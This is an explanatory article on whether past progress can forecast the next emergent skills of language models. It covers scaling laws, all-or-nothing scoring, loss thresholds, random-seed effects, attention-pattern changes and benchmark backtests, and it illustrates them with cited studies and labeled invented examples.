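# Can past progress forecast the next emergent skills of language models?

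## What would it mean to forecast the next skill from past progress?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Larger models have turned out to do things that smaller ones could not, such as adding long numbers or passing examinations. Developers did not program these skills in and did not always foresee them. One proposed way to forecast the next skills is to rank skills from simple to complex, measure how fast models have moved up the ranking, and use that pace to predict which skills come next. Whether this can work depends partly on how language models acquire skills.

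### What training makes predictable

A language model starts as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the model predicts text well. Programmers choose the learning procedure, but as CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out, they never specify how the model should do any particular task.

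Many tasks can be written as text prediction. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of translation. If the input ends with "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", a good continuation is the translation. Such an input is called a prompt, and a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question.

Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. When researchers plot loss against training compute on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, which is the same as a power law:

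L(C) ≈ a · C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L is loss, and researchers fit the constants a and b to past training runs. Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut loss by about 11 percent and a hundred times by about 21 percent. Similar formulas relate loss to the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and all of them are called scaling laws. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because too little of one limits what the others can do. They also note that loss has a lower bound for any model, because text is never wholly predictable. Above that bound, the laws have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

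A model's skills are harder to forecast than its loss. Researchers usually measure skills with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on many benchmarks rise, on average, as loss falls, but nobody can work out from a loss value everything a model can do. Ganguli and colleagues explain this by analogy with weather, where a single day varies far more than a seasonal average. They also point out that any specific task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts.

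A model can learn a new skill while its average loss barely changes. The loss on one prediction is commonly measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose that one prediction in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a model goes from giving a thousand possible answers equal probability to giving the right one a probability of 1. Its loss on those sums drops from about 6.9 to zero, but its average loss over all predictions drops by only about 0.0000069, which is too small to see on a plot.

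Even the loss on a single question can hide how a model's answers change. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a test that asked models of increasing size who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones leaned toward George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. Loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size. Someone who saw only that curve would have known that the models were improving, but could not have guessed at the middle stage, in which a model responds to "president" but overlooks "second".

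### What counts as an emergent skill

The word "emergent" entered this field mainly through *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who use it for an ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against model size, they have in mind a line that stays flat at the benchmark's floor, which is zero or the level of guessing, and then turns sharply upward.

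Their best-known case is arithmetic. It comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers tested eight models of the same family on 2,000 random sums of each kind, put 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exactly correct answers. Five of the eight sizes are enough to show the pattern:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
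|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

Memorized answers do not explain the jump. The researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often came from mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which look more like errors in calculation than in recall.

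Suppose a forecaster had this table without its last two rows and wanted to predict the score on three-digit addition at 175 billion parameters. A straight line from the smallest model to the 6.7-billion one, drawn against the logarithm of size, gives about 1.5 percent. A power law through the same two points gives about 4 percent. The true figure was 80 percent. Wei and colleagues mean this kind of error when they write that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

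The paper presents the claim as a consequence of its definition, but it doesn't quite follow. A skill that is absent in small models and present in large ones may still arrive gradually, or some other measurement might have given warning of it. CSET similarly observes that the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the paper relies on both. It is better to treat emergence, suddenness and unpredictability separately. Some researchers have since argued that the suddenness is an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) reports forecasting when named skills appear in small models whose inner workings give an early sign.

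The size at which a skill appears can also differ between families of models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, did about as well as chance, while a version of Google's later PaLM with 62 billion did better than chance. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. This matters for forecasts over calendar time, because next year's model will differ from this year's in more than size. For these forecasts, an emergent skill is one that smaller *or earlier* models lack and larger or later ones have.

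*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that this usage is too loose. In the study of complex systems, they say, emergence means that a system can be described in a new, shorter way that still predicts its behavior. For example, engineers can describe a fluid by its mass and pressure without tracking the molecules. For a language model, they would require both success at the task and evidence that the network has formed new "coarse-grained" internal representations, which are compact variables that summarize many details. They list five conditions and expect at least some to hold: new organization that comes with scale, a rapid phase change, compressed internal representations, new basic elements in which the system encodes regularities, and generalization from one task to others. A jump in a test score does not by itself satisfy any of these.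 They don't consider it emergence when a computer program goes from useless to useful because someone adds its last missing loop.

One of their candidate cases is OthelloGPT, a model that was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to have formed an internal picture of the board. They are cautious even about this case, because a later study described the picture as a large collection of rules of thumb. Their definition would be useful to a forecaster if it came with a way to tell which tasks need a reorganized network and which need only a bigger one, but they say no such theory exists yet. With the looser definition, a forecaster can at least use a benchmark to check whether a skill has appeared.

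### The argument from a ladder of skills

A skill that every existing model fails has no slope to extrapolate. A long row of skills does, because models have already mastered the first part of it. That is the attraction of ranking skills, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Skills can be placed on one scale of complexity.
2. Models climb the scale at a measurable rate.
3. The rate will hold.
4. Models do not skip rungs.

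Therefore the next rung is the next skill, and the rate gives its date.

The order in which skills arrive depends on premises 1 and 4, and the timing depends on premises 2 and 3. Someone who doubts that rates are steady can therefore still hold that the ladder shows which skill comes next, though not when it will arrive.

The ranking in premise 1 has to be based on something other than the order in which models learned the skills. If a researcher ranks skills by that order, premise 4 becomes true by definition, and the ranking cannot include a skill that no model has yet. So the argument needs a complexity measure, a rule that can rank a skill before any model shows it.

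Counting digits is about the simplest such rule, and it works for addition. The largest GPT-3 scored 100 percent on two-digit sums, 80 on three-digit, about 25 on four-digit and 9 on five-digit. The rule fails when the ranking includes other tasks. The same model scored 94 percent on three-digit subtraction, well above its score for addition, but only 21 percent on problems such as 9*(7+5), which combine operations on single digits. It could restore 67 percent of words that had stray characters inserted between the letters, but less than half a percent of words spelled backwards. Someone ranking tasks by intuition would be unlikely to put those last two so far apart.

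### A worked example with six rungs

An invented example has three models, released a year apart, and a ladder of six skills. Model A reaches the second rung, model B the third and model C the fourth.

| Rung | Skill | A (year 1) | B (year 2) | C (year 3) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Repair a fault in a large program | no | no | no | year 5 |
| 5 | Write a short program to order | no | no | no | year 4 |
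| 4 | Solve a word problem with several steps | no | no | yes | |
| 3 | Solve a word problem with one step | no | yes | yes | |
| 2 | Add three-digit numbers | yes | yes | yes | |
| 1 | Add two-digit numbers | yes | yes | yes | |

The rate r is one rung a year, and the latest model stands on rung four in year 3. The forecast date for a skill at height k is then

year = 3 + (k − 4) / r

which gives year 4 for writing a program and year 5 for repairing one.

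Suppose someone argues that repairing a fault is the simpler task and swaps rungs five and six. None of the three models can do either task, so their record fits the new ladder as well as the old one, but the forecast for year 4 changes to program repair. The record does constrain the order of the rungs that models have already passed. If rungs three and four were swapped, model B would have solved one-step problems while failing at a task ranked below them, and premise 4 would be false.

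The labels can also change without changing the order. If a different complexity measure puts program writing at height 7 instead of 5, and program repair at 8, the next skill stays the same but its date moves from year 4 to year 6. A correct order is enough to name the next skill, but dating it also requires meaningful distances between rungs, which premise 1 does not cover.

If the rate doubles to two rungs a year, the formula predicts program writing at year 3.5 and program repair at year 4. If developers release one model a year, both skills first appear in model D, and nobody observes which came first. The formula gives no forecast for year 5 because the ladder has no seventh rung. The pace of progress does change. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability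 measures it examined.

In the last variation, model D arrives in year 4 and can repair a large program but cannot write a short one on request. Whether D is on schedule depends on what height means. If height is the number of skills mastered, D has five, as forecast. If it is the highest rung reached, D is on rung six and the rate seems to have doubled. On either reading, the forecast that program writing would come next was wrong, so a forecast of how many skills a model will have can be right even when the forecast of which skill comes next is wrong.

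### Four kinds of forecast

"Predicting AI progress" can mean any of four things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

An overall score combines a model's results on many tests into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds such a scale and finds that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That yearly gain is similar to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the trend continues, the best models will score about 4.4 by October 2028, but we can't tell from that score what they will be able to do. Developers and their funders can still use forecasts of this kind. Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable gains make it less risky to spend heavily on a larger model.

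A forecast can also predict the score on one existing test, using the scores of earlier models. A developer may want such a forecast before committing to an expensive training run. Forecasting is hard when the earlier models all score near chance, because their scores give little sign of when improvement will come. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25 percent, every version of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. CSET observes that policymakers care about effects in the world, which may be harder to predict than benchmark scores, so even a correct forecast may not answer their questions.

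When a specific skill is dangerous, policymakers want to know when models will acquire it, because safeguards take time to prepare. Forecasting that date requires defining what counts as having the skill, then finding a measurement that changes before the skill arrives. CSET's example is help with planning a biological attack. The RAND Corporation studied this by having teams, some with a language model and some without, spend hundreds of hours on plans that it then scored. It is hard to think of a quick test whose steadily rising scores would show in advance when such a study will start to find that the model helps.

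Experts can also misjudge a harmless skill. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Wei and colleagues recount that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

The remaining kind of forecast would identify a skill that nobody has named yet. A ladder cannot do this directly, because whoever builds it has to name every rung first. CSET says that nobody can predict capabilities that nobody thought to measure. Ganguli and colleagues stress that models accept any input, so a whole area of competence can stay unknown until someone happens to type the right request.

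People still want such forecasts. Those choosing a trade would like to know which work AI will take up next, but Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, declines to tell them in what order AI will gain skills because he finds it too hard to predict. Economists' models lack these forecasts too. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by 0.7 percent over ten years, based on the tasks that language models seemed able to affect. Epoch AI's *What AI Can Currently Do Is Not the Story* objects that such an estimate leaves out any skills models gain during those ten years.

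## Why do some skills appear suddenly when training improves smoothly?

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from under 1 percent at 6.7 billion parameters to 80 percent at 175 billion, even though loss falls smoothly with model size. One possible explanation is that the models were getting better at addition all along but the scoring didn't show it. Another is that something inside the larger models changed abruptly. Forecasters could extrapolate from earlier progress only in the first case, and only once someone had measured the hidden trend.

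### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue for the scoring explanation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As loss falls smoothly in larger models, p, the probability of getting a token right, rises smoothly toward 1. But a typical arithmetic test gives credit only when every token of the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

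score = p^L

The same formula covers any task with L steps that must all succeed. For 20 steps it gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, the chance of getting one step right rises by less than a quarter, while the score rises about seventyfold. If the task had only five steps, a model with a 0.80 chance of getting each step right would already score 33 percent. Skill at longer tasks therefore seems to appear later and more suddenly, so the number of steps is a natural candidate for a measure of complexity.

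Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At p = 0.70, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is about 1 in 1,250. On a test with 100 questions, a model at that level will probably score zero, and so will a much worse model, so their scores won't show the difference between them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the errors aren't independent. For instance, a carrying mistake in addition can make more than one digit wrong. They use the formula as an approximation, and they tested the idea behind it in three ways.

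"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, scores on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. The paper then rescored the same answers by how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, and the improvement became smooth. Additional test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

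"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any jumps, whereas jumps that came from the tasks themselves should appear under any reasonable metric. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, two metrics accounted for over 92 percent of the cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the right option gets the most probability and 0 otherwise. For the LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer. Chance may also explain some jumps, because researchers can search so many combinations of task, metric and model family.

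Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild photographs suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly.

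These tests show that scoring can create a jump and probably did create many of the published ones, but not that it creates all of them. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, but the paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Why a smoother score may come too late

A model that goes from four wrong steps to two in a sum still gets the wrong answer, so someone who needs the exact answer gains little until it gets every step right. For that person the jump is real, even if scores improve smoothly on a metric that gives partial credit.

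Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes a similar point in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height she can jump rises gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many sudden increases in test scores are like this, but he doesn't think all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many useful tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a long series of correct steps. One error can make the later steps wrong too, so an all-or-nothing score reflects what these tasks require.

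A smoother score is also easier to find after a model has succeeded. Addition breaks down into digits, so a researcher in 2019 could have counted correct digits. But Barak argues that we may not know how to break many real tasks into predictable parts before we have solved them. He concludes that even someone who could predict a model's loss precisely might not know which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. Researchers can use a partial-credit score invented later to explain the jump, but they could have used it as a warning only if they had already been recording it.

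Sometimes no score of the model's answers would have shown gradual improvement. Barak describes one of his own experiments in which both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly, though the network's weights on the relevant inputs had been changing more gradually. Some forecasting methods try to use this kind of hidden progress.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder still to forecast

On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick an option, so there is no long chain of steps to get right. The scores are hard to forecast all the same. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason in five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They followed individual questions through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

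1. The model gives some probability to the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. The scorer discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The model gets the point if the right option now has the largest share.

The probability in step 1 follows training compute closely. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. After the rescaling in step 2, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Step 3 lowered the correlations further.

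Knowing how much probability a model will give the right answer is not enough to forecast its multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model is right if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets the whole 0.6.

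As compute grows, the right and wrong options usually both gain probability. A larger model might raise the right option from 0.01 to 0.10 and the most likely wrong option from 0.02 to 0.15. The right option is then ten times as likely, but the model still gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because the result on each question depends on whether a wrong option is more likely than the right one.

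A forecaster would need a trend for every wrong option on every question. The researchers suggest that fitting such trends may be possible, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate them accurately. They also found that the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. This weakens the earlier paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, because a continuous metric can still depend on something that nobody knows how to predict.

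### Skills that wait for a threshold of loss

Other researchers have found jumps that remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text. The researchers tested the models on twelve benchmarks and plotted the scores against loss instead of size.

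A small model trained long enough to reach a given loss scored about as well as a larger one that reached it sooner. On eight of the benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the math word problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

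All-or-nothing scoring could explain the sudden gains on the word problems, which take several steps and earn credit only for an exact answer. To check whether it also explained the gains on the exams, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score. On both metrics, models did no better than guessing until their loss was near the same threshold.

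The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but the researchers don't count this as learning the subject, because the score can improve even when a model's answers don't depend on the question. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each letter 25 percent gets 0.75. Du and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the LaMDA results. In their reconstruction of the scoring, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, so the smooth curves for the smaller ones would not reflect any skill at the tasks.

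This is a strong objection to one part of the scoring account, but it doesn't explain why the threshold exists. Du and colleagues think the four late benchmarks are simply harder. They point to RACE, a reading test whose format is similar to MMLU's but on which scores improved from the beginning. Other researchers attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format.

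Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability by model size. Du and colleagues propose defining it by loss instead, as a skill that appears only in models whose loss is below some threshold. This definition accounts for small, well-trained models that outperform larger ones. However, the 2.2 threshold is specific to their training text and how they split it into tokens, so another developer's model with a loss of 2.2 isn't necessarily about to start passing exams.

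### Identical training runs with different results

A random number generator, started from a number called a seed, sets a model's initial parameters and usually the order of its training data. Researchers usually treat training runs that differ only in their seed as interchangeable. Most scaling studies train only one model of each size, so their results can't show whether a jump came from the size or the seed.

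In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and one of runs that had not. Depending on the seed, a plot of score against model size could show a steady rise or a sudden jump.

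The researchers also plotted the share of runs that scored above 20 percent. This share rose gradually with size, apart from one abrupt change at the small end of the range. But the most common score jumped from low to high once successful runs became the larger cluster. Someone who did one run at each size would typically see that jump, even though only the chance of success had changed.

The abrupt change at the small end appears to mark a minimum capacity. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Once models had three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but most runs did so only at considerably larger sizes. So a study with one run per size may miss a skill until models are much larger than the smallest that can learn it.

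Exact-match scoring doesn't explain the two clusters, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a measure with no cutoff, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued its training on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent practice questions, most runs scored near zero because they did not produce valid answers. With 10 percent, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another reached 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. For a model three times as large, 10 percent was enough for all runs to score at that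 level. The two clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test found it very unlikely that they were a single group.

This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because all 80 runs started from the same trained model. A score of 25 percent on MMLU is also no better than guessing, so the clusters mainly separate models that had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions from models that had not.

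### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examines when skills appear within a training run. The researchers used Pythia, a set of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In the main test, the model received a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. The researchers counted the skill as present if the model's most likely next token was correct, and searched the saved copies for the first one where this was true.

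The ten runs of a given size learned to copy at widely different times. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned, but all ten succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models learned sooner on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then shot up between one saved copy and the next. The answer is a single token, so L is 1 and the p^L formula cannot produce this jump. The jump also doesn't depend on wrong options, because the researchers plotted the probability of the right token directly. The saved copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so we know only that the jump happened within about 1,000 steps.

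The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Just before the skill appeared, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Just after, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to copy. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version of the model into the earlier one, leaving its parameters unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance. They found similar results for repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

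An artificial task helps explain why a model might find such a pattern all at once. The model is given 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on whether three particular bits of the original contain an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only two of those three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a model that attends to just two of them does no better. The loss on each new bit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention heads toward the right bits from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. Longer inputs made the right bits harder to find. With 32 bits, models learned only the simplest patterns within 10,000 steps.

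Abrupt gains like these can occur while the loss falls smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues favor a hypothesis from earlier work by Michaud and others that a model learns a very large number of small skills, each of them suddenly. Because the model learns these skills at different times, its average loss still falls smoothly.

The same averaging can happen within a benchmark. The researchers noticed that a model could start copying different strings at different points in training, so a score over many strings would rise more gradually than the result on any one of them. It is uncertain how far this applies to the skills forecasters care about, because the models had fewer than a billion parameters and copying a string is much simpler than writing a program.

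### Which quantity to extrapolate

If a skill consists of many steps that a model is gradually getting better at, the forecaster should extrapolate its success on one step and then convert the result into a score. The forecaster can do this even without data on single steps, because under the p^L formula the negative logarithm of the score is L times the loss per step. If the loss per step follows a power law, so does the negative logarithm of the score.

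Converted scores predict GPT-3's three-digit addition well once the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8.4 percent is known. A power law through the converted scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters predicts 82 percent at 175 billion, where the true score was 80. A straight line through the raw scores of the same two models, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts only 38 percent. Without the 13-billion model, a power law through the converted scores at 125 million and 6.7 billion predicts about 3 percent, which is hardly better than extrapolating the raw scores.

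The near-perfect forecast may be partly luck, because each fit used only two points. The conversion also helped only after the score had begun to rise from near zero. Even after conversion, the score improved far faster above 6.7 billion parameters than below. A single power law for loss per step therefore cannot explain GPT-3's jump, although lucky guesses may have distorted the scores near zero.

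If a skill depends on loss reaching a threshold, a forecaster who knows the threshold can extrapolate loss, the most predictable quantity available, to work out when the model will cross it. In experiments by Du and colleagues, small and large models followed the same curve of performance against loss, so a small model trained for long enough can reveal the threshold for a larger one trained on the same data. But if no model has crossed the threshold yet, there are no results that show where it is.

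If the outcome of training depends on the random seed, a forecaster needs to extrapolate both the share of runs that succeed and how well the successful runs perform. Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 10, 40, 70 and 95 percent chance of learning a skill, and a developer trains one model of each size. The probability that the skill first appears is 10 percent at the smallest size, 36 percent at the second, 38 percent at the third and 15 percent at the largest, with a 1 percent chance that no model learns it. Even a forecaster who knew all four models' chances exactly could not say which would be the first to have the skill.

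This uncertainty is greatest when a skill has become possible but is not yet reliable. Much smaller models will almost certainly lack the skill and much larger ones will almost certainly have it, as with copying in the Pythia models. A forecast of the next skill will probably concern models between those sizes. The seed may also affect which skill comes next. In the task with 16 bits, each new bit had its own pattern, and models trained with different seeds learned those patterns in different orders.

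## How well has past improvement on a test predicted later improvement?

A forecaster can check an extrapolation method with a backtest, which means hiding the scores of later models, predicting them from the scores of earlier ones, and comparing the predictions with the real scores. Most published backtests date from before 2025 and involve models that nobody uses any more. These backtests are still useful as history because the later scores are known.

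### Correlating one gain with the next

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and later papers reported scores on many tasks for several sizes of the same model. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses such scores for a simple check. The author compared three models of increasing size and computed each task's gain from the small model to the medium one and from the medium model to the large one. If some tasks are easy for language models and others are hard, the tasks that gained most at the first step should also gain most at the second.

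DeepMind's medium Gopher model had 7 billion parameters and its large one had 280 billion. The author compared gains on BIG-Bench tasks and on the separate subjects of MMLU, then checked whether gains on Gopher predicted further gains on DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla. Google's three PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The correlation between earlier and later gains was near zero almost every time. On PaLM's BIG-Bench tasks, R² was 0.04, so a task's first gain accounted for 4 percent of the variation in its second. The author compared the scores to a stock market index, which rises over the years although nobody can predict its next movement.

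Forecasts of the scores can be good even when the correlation is near zero. Suppose every task gains 20 points at each step, give or take a few points by chance. The tasks that improve fastest at the first step won't tend to be the fastest at the second, but a forecast of 20 points would be nearly right for all of them. The correlation only measures whether tasks that improve faster than the others keep doing so, which is what matters to someone who wants to know which skill comes next.

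### Noise, floors and S-curves

Readers of the post offered several explanations, including noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, and on a test that short, a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent will often score 45 or 55 percent by chance.

The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative, because the medium model's score enters both gains. If the medium model is lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. With nothing but independent noise of equal size in all three scores, the correlation would be −0.5. A real and lasting difference between fast and slow tasks pushes it up. If τ² is the variance of the tasks' true rates of gain, and σ² is the variance of the noise in a single score, then

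correlation = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is zero when the two variances, τ² and σ², are equal. In the author's simulation of 60 tasks with different amounts of noise, the two effects rarely canceled exactly. One reader drew the opposite conclusion, that a correlation of zero implies some real persistence, because without it the correlation would be negative. The formula supports this conclusion. The effects also don't need to cancel exactly. With about 60 tasks, chance can move a measured correlation by about 0.25 in either direction, so a τ² anywhere from 0.4 to 2 times σ² could easily produce a result near zero.

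Another reader objected that the sample size was really one, however many tasks there were, because every point on a graph came from the same three models. An unusually good training run for one of those models would affect its scores on all the tasks. The author answered only that the division into tasks wasn't arbitrary. That is true, but the post still has perhaps three cases, even counting Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM separately.

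The floor is a more serious problem for the Gopher results. Gopher's smaller versions scored close to 25 percent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so their gains were mostly luck and could not have predicted later gains. The 7-billion-parameter version's gains were negatively correlated with those of still smaller versions, as expected from noise. This objection applies less to PaLM, whose smallest model was already above the floor on many tasks.

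Several readers suggested replacing percentages with logits. The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. A rise from 50 to 60 percent then counts about the same as a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent or from 90 to 93. The author redid the Gopher analysis with logits and still found no correlation. For MMLU, the author subtracted 14 points from every score before taking logits, to reduce the effect of guessing, and again found no correlation. Rescaling cannot recover information from scores that were at chance, however. Another reader thought that the PaLM gains showed a positive relationship, especially in logits.

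Other readers proposed that each task follows its own S-curve. On this account, scores stay low, rise quickly, then level off, and the models are so far apart in size that a task can go through most of its rise between two of them. Here are five invented tasks that follow exactly the same smooth curve but start at different points on it:

| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model | First gain | Second gain |
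|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0% | 2% | 50% | 2 | 48 |
| C | 2% | 50% | 98% | 48 | 48 |
| D | 50% | 98% | 100% | 48 | 2 |
| E | 98% | 100% | 100% | 2 | 0 |

This table has no noise, but the correlation between the two gains is only 0.19 and R² is 0.04, the same as for PaLM. The exact match with PaLM is a coincidence, since without tasks A and E the correlation would be −0.5. A large first gain predicts a large second one only if the medium model is still partway up the curve, as it is for task C.

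S-curves don't fully explain the results. Logits turn this kind of curve into a straight line, so tasks with steeper lines should then gain more at both steps. The author objected more narrowly that if the results came only from scores leveling off near 100 percent, switching to logits should have changed them, but it didn't. For Gopher, the most likely cause is that the small models scored at the floor. The PaLM result could come from S-curves, noise, or both.

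The post gives a good reason not to forecast a task's next gain from its last one, but it doesn't show that a longer record would be useless. If S-curves are part of the cause, results from more models of intermediate size should help, because a forecaster could see where each task was on its curve.

### Backtests with more models

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used a longer record of BIG-Bench and MMLU scores, covering 36 model sizes, 11 designs and five orders of magnitude of training compute. Some models were small and trained on a lot of text, while others were large and trained on relatively little, so comparing them by raw compute would have been unfair. The researchers used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and data, then calculated how much compute a model with a good balance of the two would need to reach that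 loss. They fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict the scores of the stronger ones.

For a model with ten times the compute of the strongest one in the fit, the forecast of the overall benchmark score was off by 6 points on average. The error grew with further extrapolation. Extending the fit beyond the data projected that models would pass 80 percent on BIG-Bench, treated as human level, at around 6 × 10^25 operations. The projection gave a 90 percent chance of this by 5 × 10^26 operations, about eight times as much compute.

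Scores on individual tasks were harder to forecast. The error was under 10 percent on more than half of the tasks but much larger on some, particularly multiple-choice ones. The forecasts were still clearly better than a baseline that assigned each task its average past score. The researchers think earlier analyses found no predictability because they included too few models.

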